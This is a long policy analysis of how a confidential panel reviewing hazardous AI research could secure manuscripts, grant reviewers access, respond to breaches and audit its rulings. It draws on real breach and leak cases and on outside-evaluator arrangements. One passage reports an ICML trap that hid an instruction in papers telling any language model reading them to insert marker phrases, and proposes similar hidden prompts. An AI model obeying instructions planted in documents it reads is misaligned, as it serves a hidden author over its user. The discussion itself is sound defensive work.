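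F5 sells equipment that directs network traffic for many large organizations. Its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, disclosed that hackers working for a government had maintained "long-term, persistent access" to some of its systems. They took parts of the source code for its main product, details of flaws it was still fixing, and information about how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among those it was fixing and no attacks using them.

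Insurance Journal (2025) adds details from unnamed people whom F5 had briefed. They said the hackers got in during late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the company's own advice to customers. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year. One of these people said intruders typically wait like this to outlast a victim's logs, which many companies keep for only about a year because storage is expensive. F5 noticed the hackers on August 9, 2025, and the public learned of the breach on October 15, after the US Justice Department had approved a delay. Companies that submit manuscripts to a panel might face a similar wait to learn of a breach if the police asked the panel's host to keep quiet.

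### Proven and suspected leaks from partners

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers. A hazard panel might similarly give the flaw-finding code to vetted teams before publication. According to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), the program began in 2008 and has about 100 partners. Most learn of a fix 24 hours before its release, and a smaller group up to two weeks before.

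The program has one proven leak. In March 2012, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Two days later it found code online that could crash unprotected machines. Microsoft announced that the code appeared to match what partners had received under a strict confidentiality agreement (Wee, 2012, *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*). SecurityWeek reports that the researcher who discovered the flaw recognized his own work in the code, and that it also contained markers used by Microsoft's security team. In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking the agreement. Outsiders don't know whether someone at the company was careless or leaked the material on purpose.

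In 2025 there was no such fingerprint. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in May. Babu reports in *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* that Microsoft told partners about the vulnerabilities on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit them on July 7, a day before it released a fix that turned out to be incomplete. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a program that rewards people for reporting flaws, thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the information to build the attack.

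The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a leak. Childs's organization ran the contest, so he isn't a disinterested witness. Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, suggested that the attackers might have worked out the attack themselves. Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* quotes him citing a colleague in the field who had reproduced it with help from Google's Gemini. If he is right, knowing that SharePoint had a serious flaw may have been enough for the attackers to work out the rest. AI systems have become much better at this kind of work since 2025, so a hint from a hazard panel would now help an attacker more too.

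Microsoft investigated, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the company then limited early access for partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. No published finding appears to settle whether a partner leaked, but the precaution was sensible either way. The Wire China also mentions a suspicion from 2021, when Microsoft looked into two unnamed Chinese partners after another large wave of attacks.

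The rule behind Microsoft's decision shows why leaks aren't always independent. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours of discovery. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese firms in MAPP, 12 of which were also listed as supporting a flaw database run by China's main civilian spy agency. If the agency wanted something Microsoft had shared, it could ask any of these firms, and a firm that complied would be obeying its government rather than acting carelessly or for profit. A hazard panel with reviewers in several countries should therefore find out what each country's law can require them to hand over. Because one reviewer is enough to cause a leak, doubling the number of reviewers under the same law would not double this risk.

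Mercor resembles a panel more closely than the other cases in one respect, because it holds secrets from competing AI companies. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect their software to AI services. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the code was built to collect passwords and other credentials, and that it was removed within hours of its discovery. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

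An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records, and published samples. Nolan treats reports that the theft exposed customers' datasets and secret AI projects as unconfirmed. Meta still suspended its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). By July, Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach but was seeking to double its valuation, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). A voluntary panel with five member labs might find it much harder to recover from losing one.

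The breach at Mercor may also have harmed its contractors. Bindley (2026), in *USA*, reports at least seven class-action lawsuits alleging that the breach exposed contractors' recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. A hazard panel would hold its reviewers' private correspondence and financial details. An intruder who took these could work out which reviewers had read the most valuable manuscripts and which of them needed money.

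### Why these cases do not give a breach rate

Estimating a breach rate requires a count of breaches and a count of the organizations that could have had one, and neither is available here. Interaksyon described the theft from Microsoft as only the second known breach of its kind, and it had stayed out of the news for more than four years. Other companies may have kept similar breaches secret or never noticed them. No one publishes a list of the databases that went a year without a theft. The known cases are on record because a breach occurred, so their number can't show how often databases stay secure.

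MAPP comes closest to allowing a calculation. If it had 100 partners throughout the 17 years from 2008 to 2025, one proven leak is a rate of 0.06 percent per partner per year. Counting the suspected leaks of 2021 and 2025 as real would triple this to 0.18 percent. But the membership changed over time, and each partner has many employees and is told about many flaws, so neither figure can be used as p. Both could also be far too low. Investigators traced the 2012 leak because the code appeared on the open internet, where its author could recognize it. A partner that secretly passed the same code to a spy agency might never have been suspected.

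Attackers' interest also varies too much between organizations for one's leak rate to predict another's. Microsoft attracts attackers because half the world's offices use its products, whereas a new panel with a dozen manuscripts might escape notice for a while. That could change as soon as a newspaper reported that the panel held a method for breaking into hospitals.

The panel's own record won't quickly show how large p is either. If p were 0.5 percent and leaks were independent, a panel with 12 readers for each of 30 manuscripts would still have a 16 percent chance of having no leaks in its first year. After such a year, a statistician could rule out only values of p above about 0.8 percent with 95 percent confidence. That also assumes the panel would have noticed a leak. Mozilla and F5 each had an intruder for about a year or longer before noticing, so a panel could report a clean first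 year while someone was still copying its files.

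## Storing manuscripts and giving reviewers access

An intruder may go unnoticed in a host's systems for a year, so the panel has to plan for what an intruder would find. That depends mostly on where the panel keeps manuscripts and for how long. It could keep them in one central store, spread them among several hosts, or send reviewers to read them on the authors' premises. It could also give reviewers something less than the full manuscript, such as a redacted package or a mathematical proof of what the work can do.

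| Design | Who can read the full manuscript | Who can copy it | Who sees the access log | What one breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central store | Assigned reviewers and the host's administrators | Administrators, and reviewers if the system allows downloads | The host | Every manuscript on file |
| Several hosts | Assigned reviewers and administrators at the host that has it | The same people as above, at that host | Each host, for its own files | One host's share |
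| Authors' premises | Visiting reviewers and the authors' colleagues | The authors' company | The authors' company | That company's files, which it would store anyway |
| Redacted package or proof | Nobody outside the authors' company | The authors' company | Whoever stores the package | The package |

No access system completely prevents copying, because a reviewer can photograph a screen or remember the main idea. The panel can make copies easier to trace by giving each reviewer a version with small, harmless differences in wording or variable names.

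An intruder with an administrator's password could erase the log entries recording the intrusion, so the host should send a continuously updated copy of the log to another organization that can't open the manuscripts. The log should identify files by number so that it doesn't reveal which lab's paper the specialists are reading.

### One store or five

Suppose a central store has a 3 percent chance of a breach each year, and a breach exposes everything in it. If the panel instead divides the files equally among five hosts, each with an independent 3 percent chance, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14 percent. Each breach exposes only a fifth of the files, so the expected share exposed in a year is 5 × 0.03 × 0.2, which is still 3 percent.

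All the rates in this table are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Chance of some breach in a year | Expected share lost | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store at 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Five hosts at 3% each | 14% | 3% | Under 1 in a million |
| Five less secure hosts at 5% each | 23% | 5% | Under 1 in a million |
| Five less tempting hosts at 1% each | 5% | 1% | Under 1 in a million |
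| Five hosts at 3% each, a third of it from software they share | 11% | 3% | 1% |

Splitting the files limits the worst case, but it reduces the average loss only if the five hosts are more secure than the single store or attract fewer thieves. They might be less secure, because small hosts can't each afford a full-time security team. Splitting also protects much less against a total loss if all five hosts depend on one supplier, as the thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack did.

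The choice also depends on how member companies would react to a breach. If they would forgive the loss of six manuscripts but not of 30, splitting the manuscripts among five hosts is worthwhile. If news of any breach would make them leave, splitting is worse, because the chance of at least one breach over five years is 14 percent with the single store and 53 percent with five hosts.

### The NeurIPS proposal's network of hosts

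Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors send restricted evidence to a secure system run by a host, such as a national AI safety institute. Panel members would log in to read it but could not keep local copies, and the system would record what they opened. Members would receive an anonymized package with a hash from the host recording the package's origin. NeurIPS, the host and each member would sign a confidentiality agreement. Hosts would follow their existing security procedures for sensitive material and carry the legal liability.

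The agreement's termination clauses would depend on when NeurIPS published or rejected the paper. A hazard panel would need to bind its reviewers to secrecy for longer, because a dangerous training method is just as dangerous after a conference rejects it.

The hosts would form a "federated colloquium" of national institutes, independent evaluators and trusted university labs. The conference's senior program committee would match each paper to a host by subject, so a paper about autonomous cyberattacks might go to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The proposal uses several hosts because a single one could be affected by political changes, run out of capacity or lack expertise in some subjects. Relying on one host might also make it look as if NeurIPS had handed scientific review to a national regulator.

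Vishwarupe and colleagues foresee three ways the network could fail:

- Hosts might apply different standards. The NeurIPS panel would audit a sample of their statements and publish measures of how consistent they are.
- Authors might look for the most lenient host, which is why the committee would choose.
- Hosts might drop out until only one remained. A review in the third year would then either recruit more or scale the plan back.

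A network also has more places to break into. Assigning papers by subject would undo some of the benefit of splitting the files. If 20 of a hazard panel's 30 manuscripts dealt with cyberattacks and one host received them all, a breach there would expose two-thirds of the collection, and thieves could guess where to look. Under the proposal, two hosts would review a paper together when neither they nor any other host is a clear match. If both stored a copy, that paper's yearly risk in the example above would rise from 3 percent to about 6 percent.

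A hazard panel could avoid both problems by choosing where to store each manuscript separately from who reviews it. Specialists at one institute could log in to read a file stored at another, which would let the panel spread the files evenly and keep one copy of each.

### How IBBIS controls access to the Paraphrase Project

Biology already has a working system for sharing restricted research. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to redesign the toxin ricin. They sent the sequences to four companies that make DNA to order and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Virtually all passed, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. After the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the team not to distribute its paper, the researchers worked confidentially with the companies to improve their screening,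 which then caught almost all of the sequences. No one made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

*Science* rejected the team's first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team had redacted details to keep bad actors from reproducing it.

The solution was to publish the paper and let a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), control access to the sensitive data and code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the process. Researchers state their identity, affiliation and intended use when they apply, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Approved users sign an agreement with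 non-disclosure terms before receiving any material.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also declassify material once the risk subsides, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the program permanently. *Science* accepted these terms and published the paper in October 2025. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

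A hazard panel could use a similar steward whenever it rules that authors should share a method only with approved people. Funding the steward through an endowment rather than annual fees would prevent the company that did the research from threatening to stop paying if it dislikes the steward's decisions.

Two parts of the system would work less well for AI. First, the IBBIS committee checks that applicants are legitimate scientists, and a rival lab's engineers would easily pass that test. A steward for AI research would also have to ask whether an applicant's employer could profit from access. Second, approved users receive the data, so its safety then depends on their computers and discretion. For the most dangerous tier, a steward could let users run the code on its machines and take away only the results.

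The Paraphrase team also had a remedy that limited the damage a leak could do, because the companies had improved their screening by the time the team's paper appeared. A panel would have no such remedy for a stolen training method.

### The terms for evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They assess models and safety practices, not manuscripts, but their contracts are the best available evidence of what AI companies will accept when outsiders read their secrets on site. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said in September that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

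On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to a Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

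OpenAI's earlier contracts were stricter and required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything, according to excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) introduced looser arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in detail, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

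| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A few models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Within an agreed scope |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in the preset categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
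| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether redactions affected its conclusions | How redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

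OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

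Wide access doesn't guarantee an informative public report either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the one it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and said it was targeting information that could speed up other developers. METR's staff had begun work in August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the report may have been subject to terms that predated the ones Anthropic described in October.

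When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to give them the full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

Redaction can change a reader's impression without making the public text false, as an earlier case shows. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version METR read was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

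A hazard panel should insist on the right to say what it requested but didn't receive. It could also borrow from Transluce's agreement, under which a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. Someone with authority over the company would then see the evidence that the public can't.

### What reading on site protects, and what it hides

To read the flaw-finding manuscript on site, two or three reviewers would visit the authors' office and use a company computer with no internet connection. The code would never leave the building, so an intruder could steal nothing from the panel except its notes. A careless reviewer couldn't email the file to a colleague or paste it into a commercial AI system. This is the safest arrangement for a method worth millions of dollars, and it may be the only one its owners would accept.

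But the company then decides what reviewers see. It could leave out an alarming test result, give reviewers only an afternoon to read 10,000 lines of code, or assign a helpful engineer who steers the conversation. It also controls the access log, which shows which passages reviewers reread and what they searched for. Lawyers could use this to prepare a reply before the panel reaches a view. OpenAI offered some outside testers "zero-data retention", which generally means that a company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Visiting reviewers need a similar promise about their searches and notes.

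Companies find it harder to hide information in a publication review than in a safety audit, because reviewers read the document that the authors want to release. The panel can record a hash of the version its reviewers read, so that anyone can later check whether the published version matches. But a hash can't show what the company left out. If the company reports that its model finds flaws in a tenth of programs but omits a test in which it found them in half, reviewers will underestimate the hazard.

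The panel could reduce this risk by asking for a list of every experiment in the project and inspecting a random sample. The authors' managers should also sign a statement that they have disclosed all results relevant to misuse. If the company refuses access that the reviewers need, the panel should decline to rule and say so publicly, rather than issue a ruling that sounds like approval.

Reading on site is impractical for some reviewers. A company is unlikely to let a competitor's engineer into its offices, and a professor can't spend a week traveling several times a year. The panel could reserve on-site reading for manuscripts whose theft would be most damaging and use remote access to a host for the rest.

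### Redacted packages and zero-knowledge proofs

A panel could also ask to see only the version the authors want to publish. This suits hazard review, where the central question is what a reader could do with the public text. A specialist who has never seen a removed training method is in the same position as an attacker, so she can estimate how hard the method would be to work out. But she can't tell whether the authors removed too much, whether from caution or to protect a profitable method. Someone still has to compare the full and public versions when the authors want the panel to confirm that a redaction is necessary.

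If reviewers need to check a fact about the hidden part, they can sometimes use a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a color-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to prove that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and she would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which one is red.

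In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to software flaws. Their system lets someone prove that they know an input that triggers a flaw in a public program, without revealing the input. It turns the program's steps into a long list of equations that have a solution only if the flaw is real, and the prover then shows that they have a solution while keeping it secret. The researchers demonstrated this on old versions of real software, including OpenSSL with the Heartbleed flaw, which had let attackers read private data from web servers.

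The developers of the flaw-finding model could use such a proof to show that it had found a working attack on a particular program. Reviewers would know the danger was real, and a thief who copied the proof couldn't use it to carry out the attack. Naming the program would still give attackers a useful hint, so the developers should warn the program's makers first.

The proof wouldn't show how easily someone could rebuild the model from the paper, because that is a forecast about people and can't be expressed as an equation. Generating a proof also takes far more computing power than running the program it describes, so proving the whole training of a large model would take much more than the training itself. For now, proofs are useful for confirming a few narrow claims, and the panel still needs someone to read the method.

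### Deleting files and responding to a breach

Deleting manuscripts promptly can protect more of them than splitting them among several hosts. If the panel receives 30 manuscripts a year and keeps each for five years, it eventually has 150 on file. If it deletes each one after a two-month review, it has about five at any time, and a quick theft would expose 97 percent fewer. Dividing the 150 equally among five hosts would reduce the loss from a breach of one host by only 80 percent. Deletion works less well against an intruder who keeps access for a long time, since about 45 manuscripts would pass through the system in 18 months.

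Deletion has to include backups. The host can encrypt each manuscript with a separate key and destroy that key when the case closes, which makes every stored copy unreadable. The panel would keep the hash and its written reasons, edited to leave out the method. If the panel later reconsiders the restriction, the authors can resend the file and the panel can check it against the hash. Files under controlled access are an exception, because a steward like IBBIS has to preserve them.

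No one can delete what reviewers remember, so their confidentiality agreements should last as long as the restriction. Under the excerpts OpenAI published, confidentiality lapses after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret. A dangerous discovery at a university might not qualify as a trade secret, and two years could be far too short.

The panel should also agree on its response to a breach before it accepts any manuscripts. If someone took over a reviewer's account, it could proceed as follows:

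1. The host closes the account and preserves its logs and the affected machines.
2. It lists every file the account could open and treats each as stolen unless the logs show otherwise.
3. It tells the authors within a day, even if it doesn't yet know how much the intruder took. The contract should allow this when police ask for a delay in telling the public.
4. With the authors' help, it warns anyone who can limit the damage, such as the makers of software whose flaws appear in the file.
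5. The panel reconsiders its restriction.

Once a thief has the flaw-finding code, withholding it from security teams mainly hurts defenders, so the panel should quickly share it with more of those teams. Publishing it in full would usually still be a mistake, because the method is less dangerous if only one thief has it than if everyone does, and the thief may not understand it.

One named person at each host needs the authority to shut the system down without waiting for a meeting. Other hosts that use the same software should disconnect too until they know how the intruder got in, even if authors miss a conference deadline.

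## Recording rulings so that bias and error can be detected

The security that protects a manuscript from theft also prevents outsiders from checking the panel's ruling on it, so they can't easily spot bias or carelessness.

Carelessness in confidential files can go unnoticed for years. The FBI needs approval from a court that sits in secret for certain kinds of national security surveillance, and its own rules require agents to document support for every fact in an application. The US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) checked 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019 and found breaches of those rules in all 29. The department then reported 209 errors to the court, only four of which it considered material. The errors came to light only because the inspector general had access to the files and checked a sample.

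A hazard panel needs records that an auditor can check, and a public version that includes as much of their content as is safe to release.

### Navaie's procedure for restrictions

Navaie proposes a committee for each restriction that includes the principal investigator, a safety reviewer unaffiliated with the study, and at least one outside expert on the subject. A company can use its internal safety team instead of the outside expert when the necessary knowledge is proprietary. It must still appoint a named external reviewer if the paper claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. Claims that would justify a governance decision or the deployment of a model go to a standing body that keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that approve medical experiments.

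The committee completes and signs a five-part form. The entries below are invented for the flaw-finding manuscript.

| Part of the form | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale | Criminals with $1 million of computing power could break into thousands of companies |
| How plausible this is, and how much harm to expect | Likely within a year of publication; losses of several hundred million dollars |
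| Whether redaction or controlled access would help | Without the training method, a skilled team would need 12 to 18 months to rebuild the model |
| How much to release | Results in public; method to vetted security teams only |
| When to reconsider | In nine months, or when another team publishes a similar method |

A missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee then records in a public log the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the names of the members who signed.

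People can use a public correction channel to argue that a restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the restriction has continued past its reconsideration date. A challenge leads to another review by a committee in which at least half the members took no part in the original decision.

The form is the best part of this procedure because it requires the committee to make specific claims that someone can later test. The membership rules are weaker because a reviewer "unaffiliated with the study" could still work for the same company. For routine research, a company's own staff could therefore fill every seat and label a profitable method hazardous. On a shared panel, authors should give evidence but not vote.

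Appeals would also help authors more than outsiders. Outsiders can see from the log that a date has passed, but they can hardly show that a restriction is too broad without reading the committee's account of the threat. If two members of a four-person appeal committee had sat on the original one, they could block any change. An entirely new committee would be fairer, but more people would see the manuscript.

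Navaie's log covers only restrictions, but a hazard panel's worst mistake might be wrongly clearing a manuscript. The panel should complete the same form for every manuscript that gets a full review, and publish the number it clears each year. It should also mark overdue restrictions in the log, because Navaie's date only prompts the committee to consider wider release.

Even a bare notice can tip off competitors, so the panel could publish log entries in quarterly batches and describe the withheld material in broad terms such as "training code". It could also publish a hash of the completed form with each entry, so that any later change to the reasons would be detectable. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar use of hashes to let an auditor confirm that the file assessed was the one the applicant submitted.

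### The NeurIPS adequacy statement

Vishwarupe and colleagues would have their panel write an "adequacy statement" of 200 to 500 words for each paper it reviews. The statement would appear in the published paper and record whether the panel agreed with the authors' reasons for secrecy, any caveats, any limits the authors should put on their claims, which members recused themselves, and which host held the evidence.

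One caveat in their invented example is that the AI model scoring the answers disagreed with most human judges on about 8 percent of a 200-prompt sample. Another is that nobody checked whether the model being tested behaved differently because it recognized an evaluation. Readers can learn a good deal from these caveats about how strong the claim is without seeing any dangerous prompts.

A hazard panel can't be as frank, because its reasons may be hazardous too. If it explained that the training method cuts the cost of a break-in by nine-tenths, it would be advertising the method. It can still describe how it reached the ruling, including how many people read the full manuscript, whether they agreed, and whether the company refused any of their requests. When the panel withholds a paper completely, there is no publication to carry a statement, so these details have to go in the log.

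Authors who disagreed with the NeurIPS panel could use the conference's existing appeals process, with one extra panel meeting for rebuttals about the level of secrecy. This is quicker than Navaie's appeal, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone new looks at the case.

### Whether to name the reviewers

Navaie wants committee members to sign the public log by name, so that their reputations are at stake and a challenger knows who made the decision. Vishwarupe and colleagues have the panel sign by role. This provides limited anonymity, because the statement names recused members, and anyone with a list of the five to seven members could work out who remained.

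Secrecy about reviewers can keep outsiders from checking a panel's expertise. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has a group that advises on funding for research that could make dangerous pathogens worse. Congress's watchdog, GAO, found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that HHS did not disclose the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied their criteria. As a result, GAO couldn't judge whether the group had the right expertise. It recommended releasing the non-sensitive information, which HHS had not fully done by March 2025.

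HHS officials had serious reason to be cautious, since staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in this kind of research. People who review AI papers have also been threatened. In November 2025 someone used a software bug to collect the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Outsiders then harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. One person posted comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. ICLR later said the threats had left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. The organizers restored the reviews to their state before the discussion period and gave every paper a new area chair, the person who recommends whether to accept it.

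Those reviewers decided whether papers would appear at a conference. A hazard reviewer might be delaying a product worth millions of dollars, and would know a method that criminals and spies want. If a log named the people who signed each restriction, a thief who read it would know whose accounts to break into for as long as the restriction lasted.

The panel can get most of the benefit of naming reviewers by publishing its full membership and qualifications without linking members to cases. NIH does something similar for institutional biosafety committees. Under its *Implementation Update* (2025), it publishes every member's name and role and expects institutions to post redacted minutes. A hazard panel's auditor should know who decided each case, and the panel could reveal the names once a restriction ends, if the reviewers face no continuing threat. Members of a very small panel would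 remain exposed, because people could reasonably assume that all of them had read everything. The panel also shouldn't guarantee anonymity, since ICLR reviewers expected it and lost it.

### How long it takes to detect bias statistically

With enough cases, an auditor could look for bias by comparing how often different reviewers recommend restriction. In a hypothetical example, reviewers from rival firms, perhaps serving as non-voting consultants, recommend it in 50 percent of cases, and other reviewers do so in 30 percent.

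The auditor might want an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap this large (80 percent power), and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no gap (the 5 percent level). A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

The 0.4 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the chosen significance level and power. If each case belongs to one group and the groups are equal in size, the auditor needs 186 cases. A panel that hears 40 cases a year would take more than four and a half years to hear that many. By then, every member on a three-year term would have left or started a new one. After one year, the chance of detecting the gap is about 25 percent.

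| Restriction rate, rival firms' reviewers | Restriction rate, other reviewers | Cases needed in each group | Years at 40 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 42 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 30% | 93 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 30% | 356 | 17.8 |

If the panel used rival firms' reviewers in only a quarter of cases, the 50-to-30 gap would take about six years to detect. The HHS group reviewed only three proposals between 2017 and September 2022, too few for this method to work.

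Having one reviewer of each kind read every manuscript would speed this up. If the two disagreed on 30 percent of cases, about 57 cases would be enough, or 17 months' work. But the panel would then have shown 57 manuscripts to employees of the authors' competitors, which is a large leakage risk to take for one statistic.

A gap wouldn't prove bias. The panel might call in rival firms' specialists for the most dangerous manuscripts, or those specialists might recognize dangers that others miss. Assigning eligible reviewers at random would account for differences between manuscripts, but an auditor would still have to read the files to find out who was right.

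### Checks that work with few cases

Duplicate review of a single manuscript can expose a serious problem. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes an undercover test in which GAO investigators invented a surgical device and sent the same plan for a human trial to three commercial ethics boards. One board's members thought the plan was "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously, without checking a false claim that regulators had already cleared the device. A member of another board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and an employee of the third called it "junk". The test showed that one board had failed badly, but not how often such boards fail, because the investigators had picked boards with relatively light paperwork.

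A hazard panel could send four of its 40 manuscripts a year to two separate groups of reviewers. At 40 to 60 hours per manuscript, the second reviews would take 160 to 240 hours. At the illustrative leak rate of 0.5 percent per reader, five more readers add about 2.5 percentage points to a manuscript's risk of leaking, so the panel should exclude its most dangerous manuscripts from double review. When the two groups disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the auditor can compare their forms to find where their assessments differed.

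Planted manuscripts are a stronger test because the tester knows the right answer. Someone outside the panel could write a harmless paper in alarming language, or take a dangerous method that is already public and present it as a routine technical improvement. Suppose a competent panel would miss a disguised hazard 5 percent of the time. It would miss two or more out of four only 1.4 percent of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of a problem. Passing all four tests would be much weaker evidence that the panel is competent, since a panel that misses a quarter of hazards would pass all four 32 percent of the time.

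*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a trap set for reviewers at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, where some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. The organizers hid an instruction in each paper telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. The trap caught 795 reviews (about 1 percent of the total) by 506 people. It would have missed anyone who noticed the instruction or rewrote the model's text.

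A hazard panel could also use hidden prompts to catch reviewers who paste manuscripts into commercial AI systems, although it would learn of a leak only afterwards. The Transmitter quotes one critic, Atito, who called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" and said that people blame reviewers too much because they are "the visible point of failure". If reviewers are using AI because they have too many manuscripts, catching them won't reduce their workload. The panel should at least tell members when they join that it will test them.

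Recording disagreements takes almost no work. Each reviewer should write down a vote, the reasons for it and a few numerical forecasts before hearing anyone else's view. If the first votes often differ but the final ones are always unanimous, members may be deferring to a forceful colleague. The panel should keep dissents permanently, because a lone objector may later prove right.

The auditor can check reviewers' forecasts against later publications. If reviewers estimated that a skilled team would need 12 to 18 months to rebuild the flaw-finding model, and an unconnected team publishes a similar method after four months, the restriction gave defenders less time than the panel expected. If the organization that published the method employs a reviewer who argued for delay, the auditor should look at that reviewer's other cases. A lack of publications is only weak evidence that a forecast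 was right, because a rival may be using the method privately.

An auditor can also question the people who made a ruling. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes something similar for research in which AI does much of the work. Auditors would read the decision records, then question the people responsible in a meeting like an oral exam to find out whether they had understood their contributions at the time. They would look for rehearsed answers and signs of cramming. A hazard panel's auditor could pick one restriction and ask each reviewer to explain, without notes, how the training method works and why a smaller redaction wouldn't be enough. Reviewers who had signed a form written by a colleague or an AI system would struggle to answer.

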